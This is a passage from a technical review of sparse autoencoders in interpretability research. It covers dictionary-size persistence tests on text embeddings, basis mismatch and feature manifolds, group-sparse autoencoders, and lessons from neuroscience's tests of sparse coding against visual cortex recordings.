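A third theorem covers families of one general and two specific features. It guarantees that each feature has a latent that activates on the same inputs, although the latent's direction may differ from the feature's. Dorrell proved that an optimal dictionary cannot contain both members of a strict hierarchy, but for a different objective. That objective includes an L1 penalty, which absorption lowers. Peng and colleagues only limit the number of active latents, so absorption brings no benefit when the limit is high enough.

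### Tests on text embeddings

The theory predicts that many latents in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn a whole text into one vector: gemini-embedding-2, with 3,072 dimensions, and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, with 4,096. They trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million texts, and raised k from 32 to 128 as the size grew. They counted a latent as persistent if it had a one-to-one match in every larger SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

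| Latents | Gemini: persistent | Gemini: persistent when k = 128 | Gemini: matched in a run with another seed | Nemotron: persistent | Nemotron: persistent when k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 43.2% | 91.8% | 50.6% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 58.7% | 87.0% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 39.3% | 54.5% | 38.9% | 41.5% |

About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs have matches at all five larger sizes. This is strong evidence that larger dictionaries don't simply replace general features with narrower ones. At 32,768 latents, persistence on Gemini is only six percentage points below the agreement between two runs of the same size, so much of the remaining disagreement may come from differences between training runs rather than dictionary size. More common latents were also more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

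The 0.7 threshold is lenient, which matters for this theory because a latent that mixes "pet" and "cat" equally could still match one for "pet". Comparing activations instead of directions partly avoids this problem, and gave 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron at 4,096 latents.

Another prediction is that SAEs trained on different datasets share the features that are common in both. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five selections of the data, including texts from Wikipedia-based datasets and texts from the other datasets. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across pairs, while at most 15% of principal components did, with a median of 1%. Some of the selections overlap, which probably raises the upper end of the range for latents. Principal components are also an easy baseline to beat because small changes in the data can rotate them.

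Peng and colleagues tested the last prediction, about hierarchies, using the first letters of words, the locations of cities and the classification of species. On average, single latents identified both general and specific categories best in the SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. However, a general feature can disappear as the dictionary grows and return as it grows further. In the smallest SAE, one latent covered nearly all words beginning with "a". With 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" found only 24% of words beginning with "ab" and 34% of those beginning with "ap", but with 131,072 latents, the best latent found 95% and 93%.

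But k also rose from 32 to 128 over this range. When Peng and colleagues used k = 128 for the smaller SAEs too, the dip disappeared. The general latent was therefore missing mainly because the code was too sparse, which agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. So enlarging an SAE without raising k may not bring lost features back.

### From embeddings to tokens

The recovery principle assumes that every input has exactly K active features and that the SAE's k equals K. Nobody knows K for a real model, and a two-word title probably needs fewer features than a paragraph. Simulations with eight active features suggest that k can be somewhat wrong without much harm, though setting it far too low made activations much less consistent across sizes. The theory also assumes that the representation is an exact sparse sum, without noise or non-linear structure.

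Interpretability researchers mostly study activations at individual tokens, which Peng and colleagues propose testing next. Their results from text embeddings may not transfer directly. An embedding model learns to summarise a text so that related texts have similar vectors, which favours features for topics and entities. Activations at a token also carry grammar, position and intermediate results that the model needs to predict the next token. Some latents for these activations are active on a tenth or more of all tokens, while others are active extremely rarely.

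The existing evidence from token activations is mixed. The latents that recurred across seeds in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments were also more active, which is consistent with SAEs finding common features first. But most of the latents Paulo and Belrose compared had no match in the other run. A direct test would be to train SAEs of many sizes on the same token activations, with k near 200, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's measure suggests, and check whether general latents that disappear at intermediate sizes return in the largest ones.

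## What happens when the data vary continuously?

The theory so far assumes that a feature has one direction and varies only in strength. But many quantities vary continuously, such as the pitch of a tone or the direction a sound comes from, and a finite dictionary has atoms for only some of the possible values. Engineers working on radar and spectral analysis studied what happens when a value falls between atoms, and SAEs face much the same problem.

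### Between the grid points

A standard dictionary for a signal of n samples consists of n atoms, which are sinusoids with evenly spaced frequencies. A tone at one of these frequencies needs only one atom, but a tone halfway between two of them needs all n. The two nearest atoms account for 81% of that tone's squared length, and the next two bring the total to 90%. In a long signal, reaching 99% takes about 42 atoms.

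Engineers call this basis mismatch. Chi, Pezeshki and colleagues (2010) and Chi, Scharf and colleagues (2011) analysed its effect in two papers, both titled *Sensitivity to Basis Mismatch in Compressed Sensing*. According to the 2010 paper, no physical field is sparse in a basis fixed beforehand, no matter how fine the grid is.

A finer grid reduces the error but makes the atoms more alike. *Grid-free compressive beamforming* (Xenaki and Gerstoft, 2015) used L1 minimisation to locate two sound sources with a row of eight sensors, on a grid of directions 5° apart. The method worked with sources at 0° and 15°, both on the grid, but performed worse when the second source was at 17°. A 1° grid includes 17° but raises the cosine similarity between neighbouring atoms in that region from about 0.83 to 0.99. The coherence guarantee covers only one active atom if any two atoms have a similarity of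 1/3 or more.

### Covering a circle with atoms

The same trade-off appears in a simple model of an SAE. Suppose a feature takes values on a circle of radius 1, and n atoms point in evenly spaced directions around it. If only one atom may be active, reconstruction is worst for inputs halfway between two atoms, at an angle of 180°/n from each. The best coefficient is then cos(180°/n), which leaves an error of sin(180°/n). As n grows, this error shrinks, but the similarity between neighbouring atoms, cos(360°/n), rises.

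| Atoms | Worst error, one active atom | Similarity of neighbours | Average L1 norm, exact code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.707 | 0 | 1.273 |
| 8 | 0.383 | 0.707 | 1.055 |
| 24 | 0.131 | 0.966 | 1.006 |

With two active atoms, four atoms are enough to reconstruct every point exactly, because they point both ways along two perpendicular axes. But the last column shows that adding more atoms still lowers the L1 penalty. A point halfway between two of the four atoms has an L1 norm of 1.41, and an extra atom pointing straight at it reduces this to 1.

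*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves general versions of both effects. If a feature fills part of a d-dimensional subspace and at most k atoms may be active, with k < d, the number of atoms needed for an error of ε grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^((d−k)/k). With one active atom, halving the error takes about twice as many atoms for the circle and about 32 times as many in six dimensions.

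Their other proof assumes optimal codes. L1 shrinkage leaves a residual of λ along each of d orthogonal active atoms. A new atom pointing diagonally between all d has an inner product of λ√d with this residual. Because this exceeds λ, the new atom becomes active and lowers the loss.

### Circles in language models

Language models contain circular features. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped SAE atoms by cosine similarity and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, days of the week, months of the year and years of the 20th century each formed a circle in calendar order. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B. By intervening on the day and month circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the researchers showed that these models use them for calendar arithmetic. A circular feature still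 lies in a linear subspace, but one with more than one dimension.

If SAEs cover common features of this kind with ever more latents, they may have too few left for rare features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, modelled this risk with an ideal SAE that divides its N latents among features to minimise the total loss. One latent is enough for a discrete feature, but adding latents can keep reducing the loss on a manifold (a curve or surface of possible values).

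They assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−(1+α)), and that the loss on a manifold with n latents falls as n^(−β). If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N, the total number of latents in the SAE. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), because most latents go to the common manifolds. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

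Michaud and colleagues left open whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody knows α or β. They measured a β of about 0.05 for SAEs trained on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. They estimated α at 0.5 to 0.7 from two SAEs for Gemma 2, in which latent frequencies fall with rank with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74. But by their formula those exponents equal 1 + α, so α would be negative and the SAEs would be in the harmless regime. A rougher estimate of α, based on the scaling laws of language models, is 0.07 to 0.34.

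Michaud and colleagues' strongest evidence against the problem comes from features that vary in strength as well as direction. When the radius ranged from 0.5 to 2, adding latents stopped helping the SAEs after about two per dimension. The encoder is probably the reason, since an ideal code's L1 norm would still fall with more atoms. A ReLU latent has a flat activation boundary, so a latent that activates on a 45° arc of the circle at radius 1 never activates at radius 0.5 and activates on a 125° arc at radius 2. A TopK encoder can rank latents the same way at every radius. The experiments tested only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, so their reassuring result may not hold for TopK.

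They also looked for tiling in trained SAEs. Covering a circle with 24 latents would give neighbours a similarity of about 0.97, but few latents in the Gemma SAEs had a neighbour that close. In one of these SAEs, the nearest neighbours of those few were all dead. An SAE for the vision model Inception-v1 had many nearly parallel atoms, though these could be duplicates. None of the paper's 35 references concerns basis mismatch, a closely related problem that engineers had analysed some 15 years earlier.

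Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined how SAEs divide up known manifolds. In what they call capture, a small fixed set of atoms spans the manifold and is active throughout. In shattering, each latent covers its own region of the manifold. In dilution, many latents overlap and no compact set is enough to span it. They use the classical recovery theorems to prove that an ideal sparse decoder can achieve capture if its dictionary is incoherent enough.

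They then trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and measured how well small sets of latents reconstructed manifolds such as years, colours and temperatures. Accuracy kept improving as latents were added well beyond the number of dimensions each manifold occupies, which indicates dilution. In the manifold of years, some latents responded to the last digit and so were active for every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade. Someone who inspected only one of these latents would have trouble recognising the manifold.

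### Continuous atoms and groups

One remedy from signal processing is to stop restricting frequencies to a grid. *Compressed Sensing Off the Grid* (Tang, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2012) allows an atom for every possible frequency and minimises the atomic norm, which is the smallest sum of coefficient sizes over all combinations of atoms that produce the signal. Although there are infinitely many atoms, a finite convex program solves the problem exactly. For s frequencies with random phases, on the order of s·log s·log n samples, chosen at random from n, are enough to recover the frequencies with high probability, provided that they are at least about 4/n apart.

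The coherence of this dictionary is as high as possible, since it contains atoms arbitrarily close to one another. Recovery still works because the atoms that make up the signal are far enough apart. Greedy algorithms can also use this separation. Those in *Mismatch and resolution in compressive imaging* (2011) keep a fine grid, but after picking an atom they exclude its close neighbours, then adjust the chosen atoms locally. Their guarantee does not weaken as the grid becomes finer.

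These methods need a formula for the atom at each frequency or direction. For radar and sound, this formula comes from physics, but nobody has one for how a language model represents years or colours. Group sparsity only assumes that some atoms belong together. It penalises either the number of active groups or the total length of their coefficient vectors, and leaves the coefficients within a group free to vary.

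For a circle, one group of two perpendicular atoms gives every point a code (cos θ, sin θ), whose length √(cos²θ + sin²θ) is always 1. Giving a point its own atom wouldn't lower the penalty, so the penalty no longer favors tiling the circle with atoms. However, it also doesn't determine the two directions, because any rotation of the pair within its plane works equally well. *Model-Based Compressive Sensing* (2008) extended this idea from groups to other structures. After each step, its algorithm keeps the best pattern that the chosen structure allows, rather than the K largest coefficients that a standard algorithm would keep.

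Neuroscientists used groups to model complex cells in the visual cortex, which respond to an edge or grating of a certain orientation regardless of its position. A single linear filter cannot do this, because its response changes sign as the grating shifts. The classical energy model adds the squared responses of two filters a quarter of a cycle apart, so the shift cancels out just as θ does on the circle.

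In 2000, Aapo Hyvärinen and Patrik Hoyer learned such filters from natural images with independent subspace analysis. Hunter and Hibbard (2016) explain in *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* that the method computes each group's response as the square root of the sum of its filters' squared responses, and makes these group responses sparse. The filters in a group came to share an orientation and frequency but differ in phase or position. Hunter and Hibbard trained 200 two-filter groups on pairs of images, one for each eye. Only a minority of the resulting models were good at distinguishing the small shifts between the two views that indicate depth.

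### Autoencoders with groups

Dalili and Mahdavi built an SAE on the same principle, called SASA. It divides its latents into groups and activates the groups whose encoder outputs have the greatest length. A penalty reduces the number of dimensions each group uses. They proved that the best solution for a single feature of fixed strength, spread evenly over all directions in its subspace, uses one group that spans the subspace. They did not prove this for several features in superposition. They cite an older recovery condition for group-sparse codes, so this remedy came to interpretability from signal processing.

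On GPT-2, they compared 4,096 groups of six atoms, with 20 groups active at a time, to ordinary SAEs that had 24,576 atoms, with 120 active at a time.

| Measure | SASA | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Language model performance kept | 98.7% | 99.6–99.7% |
| Absorption of concept families (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% at best |
| Identifying the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% at best |
| Predicting activity from an explanation | 83.2% | 86.3–88.4% |

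The families were sets such as weekdays, countries and animals. The absorption score partly favours SASA by design, because it treats each group as a whole but each ordinary latent separately. The third row is a fairer comparison. It shows how well a classifier could identify, for example, the weekday a text mentioned, using either one group or up to six ordinary latents.

Groups can also combine too much. One SASA group responded to days, months, years and seasons, and these categories occupied different regions of its six-dimensional space. On synthetic data, groups matched to one-dimensional features used about four dimensions even with the penalty. A group therefore needs as much inspection as a set of similar latents. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) describes a related method for vision models, which uses objects in images to guide what the groups learn.

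### Neighbouring inputs

An L1 penalty corresponds to a prior under which all coefficients are independent. Grouping related latents relaxes this assumption within each group, but an SAE also treats separate inputs as independent. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, studied this in vision models, which divide an image into patches. An ordinary SAE's loss is a sum over patches, so shuffling the patches doesn't change it. The loss therefore doesn't reward using the same latent across an object, and the activation map for a staircase, for example, may have holes.

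The Spatial-SAE of Mencattini and colleagues splits each code into a smooth part, estimated from the neighbouring patches alone, and a local part for what remains. Its training penalty encourages neighbouring patches to have similar smooth parts and different local parts. They cite earlier work in signal processing for both ideas, including a 2008 method that favoured sparse codes whose active entries cluster in space.

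On synthetic images, Spatial-SAEs recovered the true concepts better than ordinary SAEs in about 96% of comparisons. Like the model, these images combined smooth and local parts, although they did not follow its exact assumptions. On the vision model DINOv2, a score for how well the best latent detects each labelled class rose from 57.5 for ordinary TopK SAEs to 65.4 for the spatial version. Some of this gain may come from letting the encoder see the surrounding patches. Spatial-SAEs also reconstructed less accurately than ordinary SAEs, with the share of variance explained 0.11 lower at low spatial frequencies and 0.37 lower at high ones, which is a large loss if the fine detail matters.

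### One feature or several?

When several latents have similar atoms and neighbouring ranges of activity, researchers should test whether they represent one multi-dimensional feature before naming each latent. If the latents are active on the same inputs instead, they may be duplicates.

Similarity between atoms is not enough to find all the latents that belong together, because two atoms a quarter of a circle apart are orthogonal even if they cover the same feature. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping latents and found that cosine similarity failed to separate the manifolds. Two measures based on which latents are active together worked best, one of which also detects latents that tend not to be active together. The comparison used only nine latents from three manifolds, but the geometry is still a good reason to check when latents are active as well as their directions.

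Engels and colleagues next reconstruct activations from the candidate latents alone and see how many dimensions the result occupies. Eight latents that tile a circle, for example, produce points in a plane. They then test whether those points can be reduced to simpler features. They rotate the plane to find the two axes that share the least information. If the axes are nearly independent, as latitude and longitude might be, two separate features describe the points better. They also look for a narrow straight band that contains most of the points, which would suggest a mixture of features that don't occur together.

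Passing both tests does not show that the feature is continuous. With the band width that Engels and colleagues use, a band can contain at most about 22% of the points if they are spread evenly around a circle and 29% if they form seven separate clusters, so the two cases are hard to tell apart. Engels and colleagues reported that the weekday circle represents time continuously, with early hours shifted towards the previous day and late hours towards the next.

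*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. Stating a clock time moved a weekday's activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much. Pushing the activation along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted, but an equally large push in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them.

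Gupta and colleagues also moved activations steadily around the circle at an early layer. The model's output changed little near each weekday and quickly in between. When they repeated the experiment at a late layer, the output changed more smoothly, so testing only a late layer can make separate states look continuous. For weekdays, seven latents may therefore describe the model's states well, but naming them separately would leave out the circular order that the models use in calendar arithmetic.

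## What did neuroscience learn by testing sparse coding against the brain?

Vision scientists proposed sparse coding as a theory of real cells, so they could compare its predictions with recordings. The first comparison looked like a striking success. Over the next two decades, researchers found that other theories passed the same test, that real cells differed from the predicted ones in the details, and that common measures of sparseness disagreed. Interpretability researchers who judge latents by whether they look meaningful face many of the same problems.

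### The 1996 experiment

A cell's receptive field is the stimulus pattern, at a particular place in the visual field, to which the cell responds. Many cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), called simple cells, have receptive fields that are localised (covering a small part of the image), oriented (preferring edges or stripes at one angle) and bandpass (preferring a limited range of stripe widths). Earlier learning algorithms had not produced a full set of atoms with all three properties from natural images.

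In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field started with ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. They filtered the photographs to even out the strength of coarse and fine detail, because coarse patterns would otherwise dominate the squared error. They then learned 192 atoms from patches of 16 × 16 pixels by minimising the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, the sum of log(1 + z²) over the coefficients z. The L1 norm and a third penalty gave similar results.

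Nearly all the atoms were localised, oriented and bandpass. Their average bandwidth, the range of stripe widths each atom responds to, was 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 in real simple cells. They were 1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about twice as long in real cells. Olshausen and Field considered these figures reasonably similar. Principal component analysis gave patterns that spread over the whole patch, and it gave the same ones for random noise with the frequency content of natural images. The localised atoms therefore depended on structure, such as edges, that pairwise correlations between pixels do not capture.

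An atom is what a unit adds to the reconstruction, while physiologists measure what makes a cell respond, and the two can differ when atoms overlap. Olshausen and Field therefore also mapped each unit's responses to single spots, as a physiologist might, and found receptive fields very similar to the atoms. The same distinction applies to each latent in an SAE, where the encoder weights describe what makes it respond and the atom describes what it adds to the reconstruction.

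In their results, training raised the kurtosis of the coefficients from 7 to 20, but it was already 7 with random atoms. Kurtosis measures how often a variable takes values far from its average, and is zero for a normal distribution. Inference under a sparsity penalty produces sparse coefficients with almost any dictionary, so a sparse code is poor evidence that the atoms are right. It is also poor evidence that an SAE's dictionary is right, because researchers train SAEs to produce sparse codes.

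### Why many theories give the same receptive fields

Olshausen and Field wrote that several other algorithms seemed able to produce similar results. In 1997, Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski obtained edge-like filters with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for components whose coefficients are statistically independent. Clustering algorithms also produce edge-like filters.

Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation*, explained why. They considered a model neuron with input weights w that learns from each input x by the rule

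change in w ∝ x·f(w·x),

where f is a nonlinear function. This rule increases the average of F(w·x), where F is the integral of f. Sparse coding with a single unit follows it, as do ICA and several models of how synapses change, each with its own f.

After whitening, which gives every direction in the data the same variance, a random filter's outputs on natural images are close to normally distributed. A localised edge filter's outputs have heavier tails, with most values near zero and a few large ones. Any F that rewards heavy tails therefore favours edge filters. Brito and Gerstner tried ten functions f. Seven produced localised, oriented filters, and reversing the sign of those seven produced random-looking filters. The other three, which were linear or symmetric, produced no oriented filters.

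These filters emerged in a single model neuron, so they do not require an overcomplete dictionary or sparse activity across a population. In networks of many neurons, the number of neurons and the image preprocessing could affect the filters' shapes more than the choice of f.

The resemblance to V1 is thus good evidence that cortical cells are adapted to the statistics of natural images, but weak evidence for the specific objective of sparse coding. Similarly, when different SAE designs all find a latent for Korean text, their agreement may reflect the text as much as how the network processes it. Researchers therefore compare SAEs with controls such as untrained networks.

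### Comparing the full range of shapes

Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, compared the shapes in more detail. He measured the receptive fields of 70 simple cells in macaque monkeys and fitted each with a Gabor function, a pattern of stripes that fades away from its centre. He expressed the length and width of each pattern as multiples of one stripe cycle. On this scale, round blobs lie near zero and receptive fields with many stripes lie far from it, whatever their position, angle or overall size.

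The cells' receptive fields ranged from blobs to patterns with several stripes. Sparse coding and ICA both predicted more stripes than most real cells had, and almost no blobs. The average bandwidths from 1996 could not show that blobs were missing, but they did hint at the extra stripes, since a Gabor function with a bandwidth of 1.1 octaves instead of 1.5 has about 30% more cycles.

Ringach thought it was too early to reject either theory, because the predicted shapes also depend on the choice of images, the preprocessing and the algorithm, and nobody had explored these effects thoroughly. He published his measurements as a benchmark for later models.

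Rehn and Sommer (2006), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, replaced the original model's penalty on total activity with an L0-type penalty, which limits the number of active units. Both models had three times as many units as input dimensions. The L0 model produced blobs, edge detectors and patterns with many stripes, and the distribution of their lengths and widths was much closer to Ringach's data than the original model's was. It also reconstructed images better than a control that took the original model's codes, removed the small coefficients and refitted the rest.

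This match was more a fit to the data than a prediction, because Rehn and Sommer tried several strengths of the sparsity penalty and kept the one that produced receptive fields most like the biological ones. They did this for both models, so the comparison between them is fair, but the close match is weaker evidence of how well the L0 model would do without such tuning.

Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, obtained a similar variety of shapes from a more realistic network called SAILnet. Its 1,536 units communicate by spikes, inhibit one another and adjust their thresholds to maintain a target firing rate. Each connection changes using only information available at that connection, which was not true of the earlier models. Zylberberg and colleagues concluded that SAILnet accounts for all the observed shapes.

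Their quantitative comparison included only the 116 of 250 macaque receptive fields for which the fitting procedure converged. Receptive fields with unusual shapes are more likely to fail the fit and be left out. Matching the range of shapes is also easier than matching how often each shape occurs in the cortex. Zylberberg and colleagues also note that L1 models with four times as many units as pixels produce a similar variety of shapes. The absence of blobs in the 2002 results may therefore have had as much to do with the size of the dictionary as with the penalty.

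Two of the same researchers, Zylberberg and DeWeese, later compared model and macaque receptive fields directly, without Gabor functions, in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* (2013). For each of the 250 macaque receptive fields, they shifted, rotated and resized every model receptive field to find the best match. They then repeated the search using the other 249 macaque receptive fields in place of the model's. This second search gives a realistic ceiling, because noise in the recordings prevents even real cells from matching one another perfectly. The models fell slightly below this ceiling. For SAEs, the agreement between two training runs that differ only in random seed can serve as a similar ceiling, as in the comparison of dictionary sizes by Peng and colleagues.

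### Changing what the animal sees

A theory of learning should also predict what happens when the input changes. Experimenters had raised kittens with one eye covered, with goggles that showed only stripes, or with misaligned eyes, and then recorded from V1. Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, imitated six such conditions by altering pairs of image patches, one for each eye. They trained three models on the altered patches: ICA, k-means clustering and a product of experts (a probabilistic model with heavy-tailed filter outputs). The table compares the experimental results with those of the product of experts. After normal input, 17% of that model's units were monocular, meaning driven by one eye only.

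| Visual experience | Cells in cats | Units in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes of one orientation | more cells prefer that orientation; more respond to both eyes | the same changes |
| Horizontal stripes in one eye, vertical in the other | far fewer cells respond to both eyes; each eye's cells prefer its own orientation | the same pattern, but only 31% monocular |
| One eye covered | almost no response to the covered eye | no unit prefers the covered eye |
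| Eyes covered in turn | 55% or 91% monocular in two experiments | 89% monocular |
| One eye covered most of the time | both eyes recover, but few cells combine them well | substantial recovery with 10% normal input |
| Misaligned eyes | about 80% monocular | 2% in the most binocular category |

This is better evidence than the 1996 resemblance because the models had to reproduce how the cells changed as well as their usual form. But all three models reproduced the changes about equally well. The only clear difference was that ICA recovered less when one eye was covered most of the time, perhaps because it had only half as many units. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that the data are too limited to rank the models, and they take the overall match as support for sparsity, which all three share.

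All three models also adapt to the statistics of their input, which could by itself explain much of the match. For example, if the two eyes never see the same thing, almost any method that learns from correlations will produce units driven by one eye. The experimental results also varied so much that they were easy to match. In the two stripe conditions, Hunt and colleagues mixed in 10% normal images, because without them the units would have lost most of their orientation preference. They suggest that this 10% might represent structure present in the brain before the eyes open, but they did not test that.

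They also designed an experiment to test a more surprising prediction. An animal would grow up seeing mostly random dots of light and dark whose brightness has a heavy-tailed distribution. The models predict tiny receptive fields without orientation, even if half of the input is natural images. Noise with a normal or uniform distribution should have much less effect. Interpretability researchers could run a comparable test by training a small language model on altered text and predicting beforehand which latents should appear, merge or vanish.

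### Two meanings of "sparse"

Researchers also wanted to know whether activity in the cortex is sparse, which depends on what they measure. Lifetime sparseness describes one cell across many stimuli and is high if the cell responds strongly to only a few of them. Population sparseness describes many cells during one stimulus and is high if only a few of them respond strongly. A common measure for both is

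S = (1 − (average of r)² / (average of r²)) / (1 − 1/N),

where r is the response and N is the number of stimuli or cells. S is 0 if all responses are equal and 1 if only one of them is non-zero.

Suppose four cells all respond to the first of four images and to nothing else. Each cell has a lifetime sparseness of 1, but the population sparseness for the first image is 0. If one cell responds equally to every image and the other three never respond, the population sparseness is 1 for every image, but the lifetime sparseness of the active cell is 0. The two measures agree on average only for statistically independent units.

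According to Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011), earlier experiments and models often treated lifetime and population sparseness as interchangeable, until Ben Willmore and David Tolhurst pointed out the problem in 2001. Willmore and Tolhurst compared several ways of coding natural images and found no correlation between lifetime kurtosis and population sparseness. Codes based on Gabor-like filters, which many researchers had assumed to be sparse in both senses, had rather low population sparseness. Principal components had the highest, probably because the first few components carry most of the variance in natural images, so the same few units dominate the response to every image.

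Kurtosis can also mislead because it doesn't show how many units are active. A coefficient that is zero five sixths of the time and otherwise 1 or −1 has a kurtosis of 3, but so does a coefficient with a Laplace distribution, which is almost never exactly zero. Kurtosis also depends heavily on how the code is computed. When Rehn and Sommer trained the original sparse coding model, the inner products of the images with the receptive fields had a kurtosis of 6.6, but the final coefficients, after competition between units, had a kurtosis of 197.

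For SAEs, the number of active latents per input (L0) describes population sparseness, while the share of inputs that activate a latent describes lifetime sparseness. For a given number of latents, the average of one determines the average of the other. With 16,384 latents and an average L0 of 64, the average latent is active on 0.39% of inputs. But half the latents could be dead, or a few could be active on nearly every input, without changing that average. A TopK SAE fixes L0 for each input but doesn't prevent either outcome, so researchers need to report the distribution of activation frequencies as well as L0.

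### Does the cortex become sparser as it learns?

*No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* (Berkes, White and Fiser, 2009) tested sparse coding by measuring how sparseness changes with age. Earlier recordings had found high sparseness, but nobody knew how high it should be in an optimally sparse cortex, and measuring a change doesn't require knowing that. Berkes and colleagues first trained a sparse coding model on natural images and confirmed that its sparseness rose as it learned. They then recorded from V1 in 15 ferrets, at ages from eye opening (about 30 days) to adulthood, while the animals watched scenes from a movie. Lifetime sparseness, population sparseness and the share of inactive units all fell with age.

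Berkes and colleagues' second test used anaesthesia. In a sparse coding network, units compete to represent the input by inhibiting one another. When the researchers weakened the connections between units in their model, more units became active and sparseness fell. Light anaesthesia appears to disrupt such connections in the cortex while leaving most of the signal from the eyes intact, so it should also reduce sparseness. In three rats, sparseness instead rose with the depth of anaesthesia.

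The rats' firing rates also fell under anaesthesia, and this alone may explain some of the rise in sparseness. If a cell fires at random with an average of μ spikes per time bin, the average squared count is μ + μ², and over many bins the measure S is about 1/(1 + μ). Halving the rate from 0.5 to 0.25 spikes per bin therefore raises lifetime sparseness from 0.67 to 0.80, even if the cell's firing is unrelated to the image.

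Zylberberg and DeWeese challenged the first test. They trained a 250-unit SAILnet from two starting points, keeping everything else the same. Sparseness rose during training when the units started with low thresholds and weak inhibition, and fell when they started with high thresholds and strong inhibition. Both networks ended with similar sparseness, and their receptive fields matched the macaque data equally well.

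Olshausen and Field's original model behaved the same way. If its atoms start out short, a unit needs a large coefficient to contribute anything, and the penalty on large coefficients keeps most units near zero. As the atoms grow longer during training, more units become active and sparseness falls. If the atoms start out long, sparseness rises during training instead.

The reply shows that sparse coding allows sparseness to fall as well as rise, so neither change can confirm or refute the theory unless researchers know the starting state. Zylberberg and DeWeese chose their starting states by hand and did not show that a young ferret's cortex begins with unusually high thresholds or strong inhibition. They accept that the difference between waking and anaesthetised animals may still be a problem for the theory.

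Absolute levels of sparseness have not settled the matter either. The review *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* (Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence that V1 may be less sparsely active than researchers once thought. It also warns that sparse activity in a brain area does not imply that the area uses sparse coding. Cells that respond selectively for any other reason will also be silent most of the time.

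### How much of the cortex did the theory explain?

A more demanding test is to predict how recorded cells respond to images that the researchers did not use to fit the model. The 1996 paper already listed properties that it left unexplained, including the preference of some cells for one direction of motion and the nonlinear responses of cells at later stages. (Later models with groups of units dealt with some of the nonlinear responses.)

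In 2005, Olshausen and Field estimated that researchers understood roughly 15% of V1. They multiplied the share of cells that researchers had sampled properly by the share of those cells' responses to natural scenes that existing models could predict. Sampling was incomplete because electrodes favour large and active cells. This rough estimate covers cells that a comparison of receptive fields leaves out. A model can match the receptive field shape of every simple cell in a sample and still explain little of what V1 does.

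For an SAE, the closest equivalents of the unexplained response are the reconstruction error and the drop in the language model's performance when the reconstruction replaces the activations. Both figures cover everything the SAE misses, which a gallery of clear latents leaves out.

### Judging latents by their best examples

Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. This is like describing a cell by the stimulus it prefers, and it has similar weaknesses. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues studied neurons in the language model BERT for which the texts that activated them most strongly in one dataset suggested a simple concept. In another dataset, the strongest examples for the same neuron often suggested a different concept, though each set looked convincing by itself.

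A feature's strongest examples also leave out its weaker activations and the inputs where feature absorption keeps it from activating. Finding those cases requires starting from the concept and checking every input that contains it.

Automatic explanation scores make this kind of judgement repeatable. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 explain neurons in GPT-2 XL, and scored each explanation by how well the activations predicted from it correlated with the real ones. Cunningham and colleagues used a version of this method for SAE latents, as did O'Neill and colleagues.

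Jing Huang and colleagues tested the explanations of Bills and colleagues later that year. They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron is active for all inputs of a certain kind and for no others. Even the highest-scoring explanations had high error rates by this standard. They also intervened on the neurons and found little or no evidence that the neurons played the causal role the explanations implied.

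Scores for rare latents depend heavily on the test texts. Suppose a latent is active on 0.1% of tokens, and its explanation, "legal language", fits all of those tokens and 1% of the rest. On a test with equal numbers of active and inactive tokens, the explanation is right 99.5% of the time. But in ordinary text, only about one in eleven tokens that fit the explanation activates the latent. A better test would include many inactive tokens from legal texts, where vague and precise explanations lead to different predictions.

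A high score also doesn't show why the latent exists. Many learning rules produce edge detectors from natural images because the images contain edges. Similarly, many methods may produce explainable latents from text because the text contains recognisable topics and phrases. The score measures whether people or models can describe a latent, so using it to support a claim about the network requires a control.

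### What researchers can do with a network but not a brain

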